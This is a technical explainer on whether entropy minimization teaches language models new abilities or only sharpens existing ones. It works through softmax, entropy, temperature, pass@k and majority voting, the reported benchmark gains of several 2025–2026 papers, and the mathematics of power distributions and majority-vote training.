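# Does entropy minimization teach a language model anything new, or only sharpen what it already knows?

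## How a language model chooses its words, and what the question is

Entropy minimization adjusts a language model to make it more certain of its own outputs. It uses no correct answers, and nobody grades what the model writes. In 2025 several research groups reported that the method raises scores on mathematics and coding tests, sometimes by a lot. Most of these groups and most of their critics think it only brings out what was already in the model. Whether they are right depends on what "already in the model" means, which is hard to define without knowing how a language model produces text.

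### From scores to sentences

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. More precisely, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the standard textbook of the field, most English tokens are whole words, while the German word "Trägheit" is split into three tokens.

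For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token *i* and $p_i$ its probability. Every token gets a probability above zero, even one that would be absurd in context. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding five to every logit, for example, doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels.

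Jurafsky and Martin give a toy example with a vocabulary of four tokens. After the words "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

To produce text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The loop stops when the model outputs a special end marker. This is autoregressive generation. Since each token depends on all the earlier ones, the probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is a product of token probabilities:

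$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position *t*, $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer's tokens before it, and *T* is the length of the answer. In the textbook's example "all" has a probability of 0.44, and "the" then follows it with a probability of 0.77, so the pair "all the" comes out at 0.34. Products like this shrink fast. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion. Even a model that is nearly certain at every step therefore spreads its probability over a vast number of complete answers, many of which reach the same final result in different words.

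### Entropy

The usual measure of how spread out a distribution is goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The entropy *H* of a distribution is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose a model has reached the point in a sum where the result belongs, and only the tokens "6", "7" and "8" are in play. If the distribution is flat, with one third on each, the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, the highest value that three options allow. If it is peaked, with 0.90 on one token and 0.05 on each of the others, the first token contributes 0.90 × 0.152 = 0.137 and the other two contribute 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.216 each, which makes 0.57 bits. With all the probability on one token the entropy is zero. (Papers on language models mostly use natural logarithms, which rescales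 these figures and changes nothing else.)

Entropy does not depend on whether the model's answer is correct. If the right result is 7 and the model puts its 0.90 on "8", the entropy is still 0.57 bits. Researchers often call a low-entropy distribution "confident", by which they mean only that its entropy is low. So we can expect lowering entropy to help only where the answers a model is more confident in also tend to be correct. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the key assumption that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be correct when it is confident.

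### Temperature and greedy decoding

The network supplies a probability for each possible next token, and whoever runs it must choose a rule for picking one. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Jurafsky and Martin describe the results as generic and often repetitive, but greedy decoding remains common in tests, where a repeatable score is useful. Another rule is to draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Any single odd token is very unlikely to be drawn, but there are so many of them that one turns up often enough to spoil a text.

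The usual compromise is to divide every logit by a number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature below one increases the differences between logits, and a temperature above one reduces them. The table shows the effect on the four-token example. The probabilities come from Jurafsky and Martin, and the entropy in the last column is calculated from the same logits.

| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" | Entropy in bits |
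|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. The network, its logits and the ranking of the four tokens are the same in every row. Lowering the temperature can therefore reduce a model's entropy as far as we like without teaching the model anything.

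Picking the most probable token at each step can miss the most probable answer. For example, suppose the first token is "A" with a probability of 0.55 or "B" with a probability of 0.45. After "A", the text can continue in two ways, each with a probability of 0.5, while after "B", one continuation has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "A" and ends on an answer with a probability of 0.275, but the most probable answer starts with "B" and has a probability of 0.405.

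### Where the probabilities come from

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the tokens that really came next more probable. A model picks up most of its information about the world during this stage. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, predicting the last word of a sentence can teach a model that the square root of 4 is 2, or that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*.

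Post-training covers all training after pretraining. It usually includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good responses, and further training on people's preferences between responses. The base model is the model before the post-training under study. Depending on the experiment, it may have had only pretraining or may have already gone through instruction tuning.

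The difference matters because a newly pretrained model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with a lack of knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. Given a prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced a similar request about gravity. That is a sensible guess at the next item in a list of exercises, but it scores zero as an answer.

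A further stage is reinforcement learning with an outside reward. The model writes answers to a problem, and a program checks each one against a known solution or runs it through a set of tests. Training then makes the answers that passed more probable and those that failed less probable. These checks give the model outside information about which answers are right. Entropy minimization provides no such information, because its training signal comes entirely from the model's own probabilities.

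### Three ways to keep score

Researchers measure this on test sets, which are collections of problems with known answers. Because sampling is random, they often draw many answers per problem, and they can summarize the results in different ways.

- Average accuracy is the share of sampled answers that are correct.
- Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.
- Maj@k is the accuracy of the most frequent answer among *k* samples.

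Average accuracy, pass@k and maj@k can differ widely on the same problem. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many different wrong answers, its average accuracy is 0.40, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92, and its maj@k rises toward 1 as the number of samples grows. If it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, pass@5 is still 0.67, but maj@k falls toward 0 as the number of samples grows, because the wrong answer becomes more certain to win the vote.

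Nobody knows the true percentages, of course. The standard estimate of pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Researchers draw *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and work out the chance that a random handful of *k* from that pool contains at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two of ten answers are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Putting the observed 20% into the simpler formula from the previous paragraph would give 0.67, and this shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average.

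*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) uses the gap between pass@k and maj@k to measure how often a right answer appears among the samples but loses the vote. When the right answer wins, the gain over a single answer can be large. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) tested Minerva, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model scored 33.6% with one answer per problem and 50.3% with a majority vote over 64. The paper's explanation is that there are many ways to get a problem wrong and very few to get it right, so wrong answers vary while correct ones agree. The weights were identical in both runs, so the gain of nearly 17 points came from sampling more answers and taking a vote.

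### The puzzle

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that Alibaba built for mathematics, by minimizing entropy on a single problem without its solution. Ten steps of this training raised the model's score on a 500-problem test from 53.0 to 78.8, measured as average accuracy over eight answers per problem. (Elsewhere the paper confusingly labels the formula for average accuracy pass@k.) Since the training included no correct answers, the question is whether the model already had the ability to solve these problems.

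Asking whether a base model could already solve a problem is only useful if we fix a number of attempts or an amount of computation. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so without a limit the model could have produced every correct solution, along with every possible page of gibberish. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), for example, allows eight attempts per question when it looks for abilities that a single attempt would miss. The limit was set at eight partly to save computation, and more attempts could reveal more abilities.

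One of four candidate explanations for the gain is sharpening, in which probability moves toward outputs that the base model already scores as more certain. Both teams lean toward this explanation. Agarwal and colleagues write that researchers had underappreciated the reasoning capabilities of pretrained models, and Gao and colleagues write of unlocking potential "without adding new knowledge".

New knowledge is information about the world that no amount of computation could have recovered from the base model. A new capability is reliable success on problems that the base model could not solve within a stated budget of attempts or computation. A model might gain a new capability without learning any new facts.

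The last candidate is a measurement artefact, where the score rises but the model's mathematics doesn't improve. Grading programs often expect the final answer in a set format and give no credit for the right number presented in the wrong way. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which also trains models on their own confidence, reports that some of its Qwen mathematics models started with scores at or near zero because they struggled to follow instructions, so their gains were large. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) also discusses a connection between its gains and format correction.

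More than one of these may be true at once. A 26-point rise could come partly from format and partly from sharpening, and the proportions may differ in another model.

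## How entropy minimization works and what it gains

### From image classifiers to language models

Entropy minimization is older than language models. Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed it in 2004 for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes. A person has to supply each label, so developers often have a few labelled examples and a great many unlabelled ones. Grandvalet and Bengio trained a classifier to fit the labelled examples and to be confident about the rest. They maximized

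$$L(\theta) - \lambda H(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, *L* measures the fit to the labels, *H* is the entropy of the predictions on unlabelled examples, and $\lambda$ sets how much the entropy counts.

Unlabelled examples carry no information about the right classes unless we assume something about how the two are related. Grandvalet and Bengio assumed that the classes are well separated, so the boundary between them should run through a region with few examples. In simulations where this was true, their method had an average error of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for a classifier that ignored the unlabelled examples and 10.4% for one that had every label. In another simulation, the true boundary cut through the middle of two clusters. Tuning on the labelled examples then set $\lambda$ close to zero, which effectively switched off the entropy term and kept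 the false assumption from harming the classifier.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) later removed that protection by adapting trained image classifiers during use, without any labels. For each batch of new images, it made a small update to less than 1% of the network's parameters to lower the entropy of the predictions. Its error rate on a standard set of corrupted images was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a method that only recomputed the network's normalization statistics. Wang and colleagues justified the approach by observing that lower-entropy predictions were wrong less often. The method failed on a classifier trained on handwritten digits and then used to read house numbers in street photographs, raising its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

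*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) was an early application of entropy minimization to language models. Its method samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and rewards each answer in proportion to the size of its group. This lowers the entropy over meanings. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on mathematics tests rose from 30.7% to 48.1%. A model could also earn this reward by repeating one wrong answer, so Zhang and colleagues left out questions on which the entropy was very high or very low.

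Agarwal et al. and Gao et al. instead use the entropy of individual tokens, and the mathematics is simple enough to do by hand.

### What the loss does to one set of logits

A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. The loss of Gao and colleagues is the average entropy over the *T* tokens of an answer that the model itself has written:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EM}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

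Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's distribution at position *t*, in which token *v* has probability $p_t(v)$. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose first that we can adjust the logits at a single position directly, as if they were free parameters. Raising the logit of token *k* raises its probability and takes the difference from all other tokens in proportion to their own probabilities:

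$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_k} = p_i\,(\mathbf{1}[i=k] - p_k)$$

The bracketed indicator is one when *i* and *k* are the same token and zero otherwise. Putting this into the derivative of the entropy gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -\sum_i (\log p_i + 1)\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\log p_k + p_k\sum_i p_i\log p_i = -p_k(\log p_k + H)$$

The "+1" drops out because the changes in probability add up to zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) reach the same expression in their analysis of reinforcement learning, *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*.

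Gradient descent lowers the entropy $H$ by adding $\eta p_k(\log p_k + H)$ to each token's logit, where $\eta$ is the step size and $p_k$ is the token's probability. The logit rises if $p_k$ is greater than $e^{-H}$ and falls if it is smaller. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, $H$ is about 1.03 nats and $e^{-H}$ is about 0.36, so only the first token's logit rises. The table shows one step with $\eta = 1$.

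| Probability before | log *p* + *H* | Push on the logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.337 | +0.168 | 0.561 |
| 0.3 | −0.174 | −0.052 | 0.270 |
| 0.2 | −0.580 | −0.116 | 0.169 |

The entropy falls to 0.98 nats. Further steps continue in the same direction until the first token has nearly all the probability. The method can only strengthen an existing preference. If the three tokens had started with exactly one third each, they would all have been exactly at the threshold, and their probabilities would not have changed.

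The most probable token always remains the most probable. Entropy is the average of $-\log p_i$, and the top token has the smallest such value, so its probability is at least $e^{-H}$ and its push is never negative. Above that threshold, the push grows with the probability, so no other token can narrow the gap, however large the step.

The order can change among less likely tokens. The push is zero at zero probability, reaches its most negative value at a probability of $e^{-(H+1)}$, and rises as probability increases further. A token near that low point loses more than a much rarer one, whose push is negligible because it is multiplied by a tiny probability. The rarer token can then overtake it. Proposition 1 of Agarwal and colleagues states both results and contrasts them with temperature, which never changes the order of tokens.

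The proof of the second result allows an arbitrarily large step, and changing the order of the tokens does require a large one. Take five tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.08 and 0.02. Per unit of step size, the fourth token's logit changes by −0.111 and the fifth's by −0.055. Their logits start 1.39 apart, so closing the gap takes a step size of about 25. A step of 30 puts the fifth token ahead of the fourth, but by then the top token has almost all the probability, and the fourth and fifth each have less than one in ten million. With very small steps the order would never change, because two tokens with equal probabilities get equal pushes, so neither can pass the other.

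### Why training the weights is different

Nobody can set the logits of a trained network one position at a time. Training changes the weights, and the same weights produce the logits at every position of every text. The gradient for a weight $\theta$ adds up contributions from all of them:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{EM}}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{k} \frac{\partial H_t}{\partial z_{t,k}}\,\frac{\partial z_{t,k}}{\partial \theta}$$

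The first factor is the one worked out above. The second depends on the network's structure and can link positions that have nothing else in common.

Suppose a language model assigns probabilities of 73% to "A" and 27% to "B" at one position, and 55% to "C" and 45% to "D" at another. Suppose also that increasing one shared weight widens the logit gap between "A" and "B" and narrows the gap between "C" and "D" by the same amount. Increasing the weight initially lowers entropy at the first position about four times as fast as it raises entropy at the second, so training increases the weight. Once each logit gap has shifted by 0.5, the probabilities are 82% and 18% at the first position, and 43% and 57% at the second. The total entropy has fallen from 1.27 to 1.16 nats, and the top token at the second position has changed from "C" to "D".

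So the guarantee that the top token stays the same applies only when the logits are adjusted directly, because training changes weights that many predictions share. A model can give different answers after entropy minimization even under greedy decoding, and training on one problem can change its answers to others. Wang and colleagues made use of shared parameters in their image classifiers. They note that minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, putting all the probability on the leading class, and they avoided it by optimizing a batch of predictions together.

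This mechanism does not favour correct tokens. In the example, "D" became the most likely token because of how the weights happened to be set. If the changed tokens in a real model tend to be improvements, that must be because of how pretraining set the weights.

### Three variants

Agarwal and colleagues tested three ways of lowering a model's entropy. The first two change the weights.

EM-FT (for fine-tuning) samples one answer per prompt and applies gradient descent to the token entropies directly, as in the derivation above. EM-RL uses reinforcement learning on four answers per prompt, with the model's confidence in each answer as the reward. This is an intrinsic reward, meaning that it comes only from the model's own probabilities, and it exists in two versions:

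$$r_{\text{seq}}(y) = \log p(y \mid x), \qquad r_{\text{tok}}(y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

The sequence version rewards answers that are probable as a whole, while the token version rewards answers where the model had few likely options at each step. Both rewards add up over the answer's tokens, so longer answers tend to score lower.

EM-FT and EM-RL lower entropy in different ways. The expected entropy of a model's output depends on the weights through both the distribution at each position and which texts the model writes. EM-FT uses only the first dependence, making the model more certain at each position in the texts it has sampled. The token version of EM-RL uses only the second, making the model more likely to write texts on which it was already certain.

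For mathematics they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 problems, and for coding they trained Eurus-2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of the same model, on 25,000. They compared the results with GRPO and RLOO, two standard algorithms for reinforcement learning with an outside reward. Both score an answer relative to other answers sampled for the same prompt. The mathematics average in the table covers five test sets, and all scores are percentages.

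| Method | MATH-500 | AIME | Minerva | Mathematics average | LeetCode | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.8 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 24.9 | 26.1 | 18.4 |
| RLOO | 73.0 | 23.3 | 31.2 | 43.9 | 28.3 | 26.7 |
| GRPO | 71.8 | 21.1 | 25.0 | 42.1 | 25.0 | 25.8 |
| EM-FT | 67.2 | 14.4 | 33.1 | 40.2 | 28.3 | 17.2 |
| EM-RL (sequence) | 67.2 | 21.1 | 30.9 | 41.6 | 31.1 | 21.7 |
| EM-RL (token) | 70.8 | 18.9 | 30.9 | 42.9 | 29.5 | 24.5 |

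On mathematics, training without answers achieved most of what training with answers did. The token version of EM-RL even scored 0.8 points higher than GRPO on average, though entirely because of Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate science problems. EM-FT scored 40.2 with about a thirteenth of the computation.

The gains vary more across benchmarks than the averages suggest. On 90 hard competition problems from AIME, EM-FT solved one fewer than the base model. Its LiveCodeBench score also fell, from 18.4 to 17.2. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that LiveCodeBench may differ from the pretraining data because it regularly adds new problems. This can't be the full explanation, since the token version of EM-RL gained six points on the same problems.

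The method's training signal contained no correct answers, but the researchers did use labels in a small way, to decide when to stop training. For every method, they watched accuracy on a labeled validation set. They stopped EM-FT after 40 steps and the reinforcement learning methods after 100.

### Lowering entropy without training

The third variant, EM-INF (for inference), does not change the model's weights. At each position, the network computes its logits as usual, and then 5 to 15 steps of gradient descent adjust those logits to reduce their entropy. This is exactly the free-logit case. The adjustment stops when entropy reaches a floor, typically between 0.1 and 0.5, because going further would amount to greedy decoding. The next token must then be sampled from the adjusted distribution, since greedy decoding would pick the same token with or without the adjustment.

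The main result is on SciCode, a benchmark of programming tasks written by scientists. Its test set has 65 main problems, divided into 288 subproblems. Agarwal and colleagues compared EM-INF with adaptive temperature, which lowers the temperature at each position until the entropy reaches a target. The scores below come from runs with background knowledge in the prompt.

| Model and method | Subproblems (%) | Main problems (%) |
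|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 25.4 | 4.6 |
| with adaptive temperature | 28.8 | 7.6 |
| with EM-INF | 27.1 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4 | 12.3 |

With EM-INF, an open model solved seven main problems, up from three. GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of 2024, solved six but remained well ahead on the subproblems.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute EM-INF's lead over adaptive temperature on SciCode to Proposition 1. They argue that the model is very uncertain on these problems, so EM-INF can reorder the lower-ranked tokens, which probably leads to better chains of reasoning. The evidence for this is thin, because the lead is only two main problems out of 65, and adaptive temperature did better on the more numerous subproblems. Adaptive temperature also had the higher mathematics average for two of the three models they tested. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,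 for example, the average rose from 40.5 to 43.3 with adaptive temperature and to 42.0 with EM-INF. Because adaptive temperature cannot reorder tokens, most of the benefit on these tests seems to come from making the distribution more peaked.

### One problem and ten steps

Gao and colleagues used the same kind of direct gradient descent as EM-FT but trained on a single problem, which they picked because the base model answered it inconsistently. The model writes 64 answers to it at a temperature of 0.5, and an update lowers their average token entropy. They stopped after ten such updates, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, because scores decline afterwards.

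Their example of a suitable problem concerns the pressure of wind on a sail, which varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind's velocity. The dataset gives the solution as 12.8 miles per hour, but the correct figure is 12.7, the cube root of 2,048. An error like this doesn't affect the loss, because the loss is computed without the solution.

The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on all six tests were as follows.

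| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 53.0 | 78.8 | 25.8 |
| Minerva Math | 11.0 | 35.3 | 24.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 17.2 | 39.7 | 22.5 |
| AMC23 | 44.1 | 70.3 | 26.2 |
| KK (logic puzzles) | 1.0 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| MBPP (coding) | 48.9 | 65.1 | 16.2 |
| Average | 29.2 | 51.1 | 21.9 |

The average gain across all six tests is large, at 21.9 points, though the paper misstates it as 24.9 in one place and 24.7 (the mean over the four mathematics tests alone) in another. The average score of 51.1 equals that of the best model in the paper's comparison, which was trained with more than 600 steps of reinforcement learning on 129,000 problems. Several other models scored between 44.8 and 49.3.

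These are peak scores, however. When the team repeated the training, changing only the random seed, the average on the mathematics tests varied by up to a factor of two. They preferred a temperature of 0.5 partly because results vary more there, which makes a high maximum more likely. A typical run would therefore gain less than the table shows. Training the same model on many problems didn't help, and its average was 43.0.

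Gao and colleagues measured a score of 53.0 on MATH-500 for the model before entropy minimization, while Agarwal and colleagues measured 43.8 for the same model on the same 500 problems. Because these baselines differ by about nine points, the gains in the two papers are not directly comparable.

The content of the training problem cannot explain the gain, whatever its true size, because the problem is about a sail and involves no number theory or Python. If the model got better at both, the training must have changed something more general than its knowledge of that problem.

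### Two close relatives

The method in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, known as RENT, is almost the same as the token version of EM-RL. It divides the entropy by the length of the answer, which removes the direct penalty on long answers:

$$R_{\text{RENT}}(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

GRPO then uses this reward instead of checking answers against the solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH-500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. For most benchmarks, RENT trained the model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The exception was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that has a separate training set. The same model improved only from 90.6% to 91.1% there, but it had little room left to improve.

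Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a different measure of confidence, which they call self-certainty. It is the average distance between the model's distribution and a uniform distribution *U* that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

$$\text{self-certainty}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} \log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

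KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. Entropy corresponds to the same divergence with its arguments swapped, since $\mathrm{KL}(p_t \| U) = \log|V| - H_t$.

Entropy weights each token by its probability, so the likely tokens dominate. The swap makes self-certainty weight all tokens equally, so it depends mostly on how improbable the thousands of irrelevant tokens are. If we adjusted the logits directly to increase self-certainty, the change in token *k*'s logit would be proportional to $p_k - 1/|V|$. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that raises the logit of every token with a probability above about 0.0007%, including any plausible alternative to the most likely token. Entropy minimization raises only the logits of tokens with a probability above $e^{-H}$, so it lowers the logits of most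 of those alternatives.

Zhao and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition math problems, once with self-certainty as the reward and once with GRPO and the correct answers. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2% with self-certainty and to 63.6% with the correct answers. Neither run included training on coding, but self-certainty raised the model's score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the correct answers lowered it to 8.5%.

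## What sharpening means exactly

Researchers use "sharpening" for several different changes to a model. Some of these changes have opposite effects on the probability of the same answer, so evidence against one kind of sharpening may not count against the others.

### A tilt toward a self-reward

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give a general definition. They start with a self-reward, which is a score for each answer that depends only on the base model. Sharpening is any process that tilts the base model toward answers with a higher self-reward. A fully sharpened model gives the highest-scoring answer every time:

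$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$$

The self-reward could be the probability of the answer, the share of samples that reach the same result, or the grade the model gives its own answer when prompted to judge it. The definition doesn't include correctness. Huang and colleagues use a separate term, the sharpening mechanism, for the observation that answers with a high self-reward also tend to do well on the task.

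This definition is so broad that, with a free choice of self-reward, we could describe almost any change in a model as a shift toward something the base model scores highly. So the claim that a method "only sharpens" is hard to test unless its proponents say which self-reward they mean.

Most of the theory in the paper concerns one choice, the log-probability of the whole answer:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid x)$$

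where *p* is the base model. In this maximum-likelihood case, a sharpened model puts nearly all its probability on the base model's single most probable answer, for nearly all prompts. It is easy to compute the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every model. Huang and colleagues regard that answer as a form of hidden knowledge, and they see training as a way to make it cheap to reach rather than as a source of new information.

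Any method that finds the most probable answer by sampling needs more samples the rarer that answer is. Long answers can require an enormous number, so in practice sharpening only finds answers that are probable compared with the others in a sample. Sharpening doesn't have to put all the probability on the most probable answer, because greedy decoding is certain to find that answer once it has more than half of the total.

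Developers often add a penalty to keep the trained model π close to the base model, with a weight β:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log p(y \mid x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

The best solution to a problem of this form multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where *r* is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. Here the reward is $\log p$, so the multiplier is $p^{1/\beta}$ and the solution is

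$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

This is a power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power above one. With β = 1 the power is 2. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most probable answer.

### Tokens, whole answers and final results

The power distribution differs from a lower temperature, though the two are easy to confuse because both raise probabilities to a power. Suppose a model writes two-token answers. The first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, ten endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has probability 0.06. After B, one ending has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the complete answers have probabilities 0.36 and 0.04.

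A temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales the probabilities at each position, so the first token is A with a probability of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. The power distribution with power 2 squares the probabilities of complete answers instead. The ten answers that start with A get a total weight of 10 × 0.0036 = 0.036, and the two that start with B get 0.1296 + 0.0016 = 0.1312. After rescaling, the first token is B with a probability of 78%.

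Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two methods differ in general and call the belief that they are equivalent a common misconception. With a power of α, the weights that the two methods give to a first token are

$$w_{\text{temperature}} = \Big(\sum_{\text{endings}} p\Big)^{\alpha}, \qquad w_{\text{power}} = \sum_{\text{endings}} p^{\alpha}$$

Temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of a token's possible continuations before applying the power, so one likely continuation counts the same as ten unlikely ones with the same total probability. The power distribution applies the power to each continuation before adding them up, so it favours tokens with a few highly probable continuations.

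At each position, temperature sampling divides by the sum of the powered probabilities. According to *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), temperature sampling matches the power distribution if and only if the product of these sums is the same for every answer. In the example, the product is 0.52 × 0.10 = 0.052 for answers through A and 0.52 × 0.82 = 0.43 for answers through B. Because temperature sampling divides by a smaller number for answers through A, their odds relative to answers through B are about eight times as high as under the power distribution.

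The gap widens as the power increases. At a power of 20, temperature sampling starts with A more than 99.9% of the time, while the power distribution starts with B more than 99.9% of the time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's, also constructs a two-token case in which the two distributions barely overlap. The power distribution depends on every possible continuation, so sampling from it takes much more computation than sampling at low temperature. Researchers have developed samplers that approximate the power distribution, including the one in *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026).

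Token reranking is a change in the order of the next-token probabilities at some point in a text. Lowering the temperature never causes it. The power distribution did in the example, where it moved B ahead of A without changing the order of the complete answers. So a change in a model's top token isn't evidence against sharpening of whole answers. Lowering the temperature can change the order of complete answers while keeping the order of tokens. At a temperature of 1/6, each answer through A has a probability of 0.092 and the likely answer through B has 0.081, although the base model gives that B answer six times the probability of each A answer.

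On a mathematics test, only the final result counts. Suppose all ten answers through A reach 12 in different ways, while the likely answer through B gives 15. The most frequent result is then 12, with a probability of 0.6, and a method that concentrates on the most frequent result will always start with A. If the ten answers all gave different results, the most frequent result would be 15, and the method would always start with B.

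The table shows the case in which all ten agree.

| Method | Starts with A | Likely answer through B | What stays in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.36 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.30 | Tokens at each position |
| Power 2 on whole answers | 0.22 | 0.78 | Whole answers |
| Only the most frequent result | 1.00 | 0.00 | The top final result |

This conflict also appears in real models. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026, *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*) took majority votes over several answers, replacing ordinary sampling with power sampling at a power of 4. Accuracy fell in seven of the nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by up to 18.5 points. In one case they examined closely, the total probability of correct answers rose, but the strongest wrong result gained even more, so the correct result's lead shrank. This can happen because sharpening can give one highly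 probable text with a wrong result more weight than many moderately probable texts that agree on the right one.

### What majority-vote training converges to

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a result about training on the most frequent answer. The method samples several answers to a problem, finds the most common final result, and gives a reward of one to every answer that reached it and zero to the rest. Let *p* now stand for the probability that the model gives the majority result. An ideal update, which solves the penalized problem exactly, changes it to

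$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each update multiplies the odds of the majority result by $e^{1/\beta}$. If its probability starts at 0.40 and β = 1, the first update raises the odds from 0.67 to 1.81, which is a probability of 0.64. The next two updates raise the probability to 0.83 and then 0.93.

This process converges (Theorem 1). In the limit, the model gives only answers that reach the initial majority result. Those answers keep their relative probabilities from the base model, because an ideal update multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. The limit of the power distribution, by contrast, leaves only the single most probable text.

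The theorem assumes that the majority result never changes during training and that every update makes it more probable. The second assumption is too weak for the proof, since a probability could rise from 0.40 to 0.45 to 0.475 and so on without ever passing 0.5. In their appendix, He and colleagues therefore require each update to cover at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal one. In the theorem, the remaining probability eventually shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per step, but this rate holds only for ideal updates.

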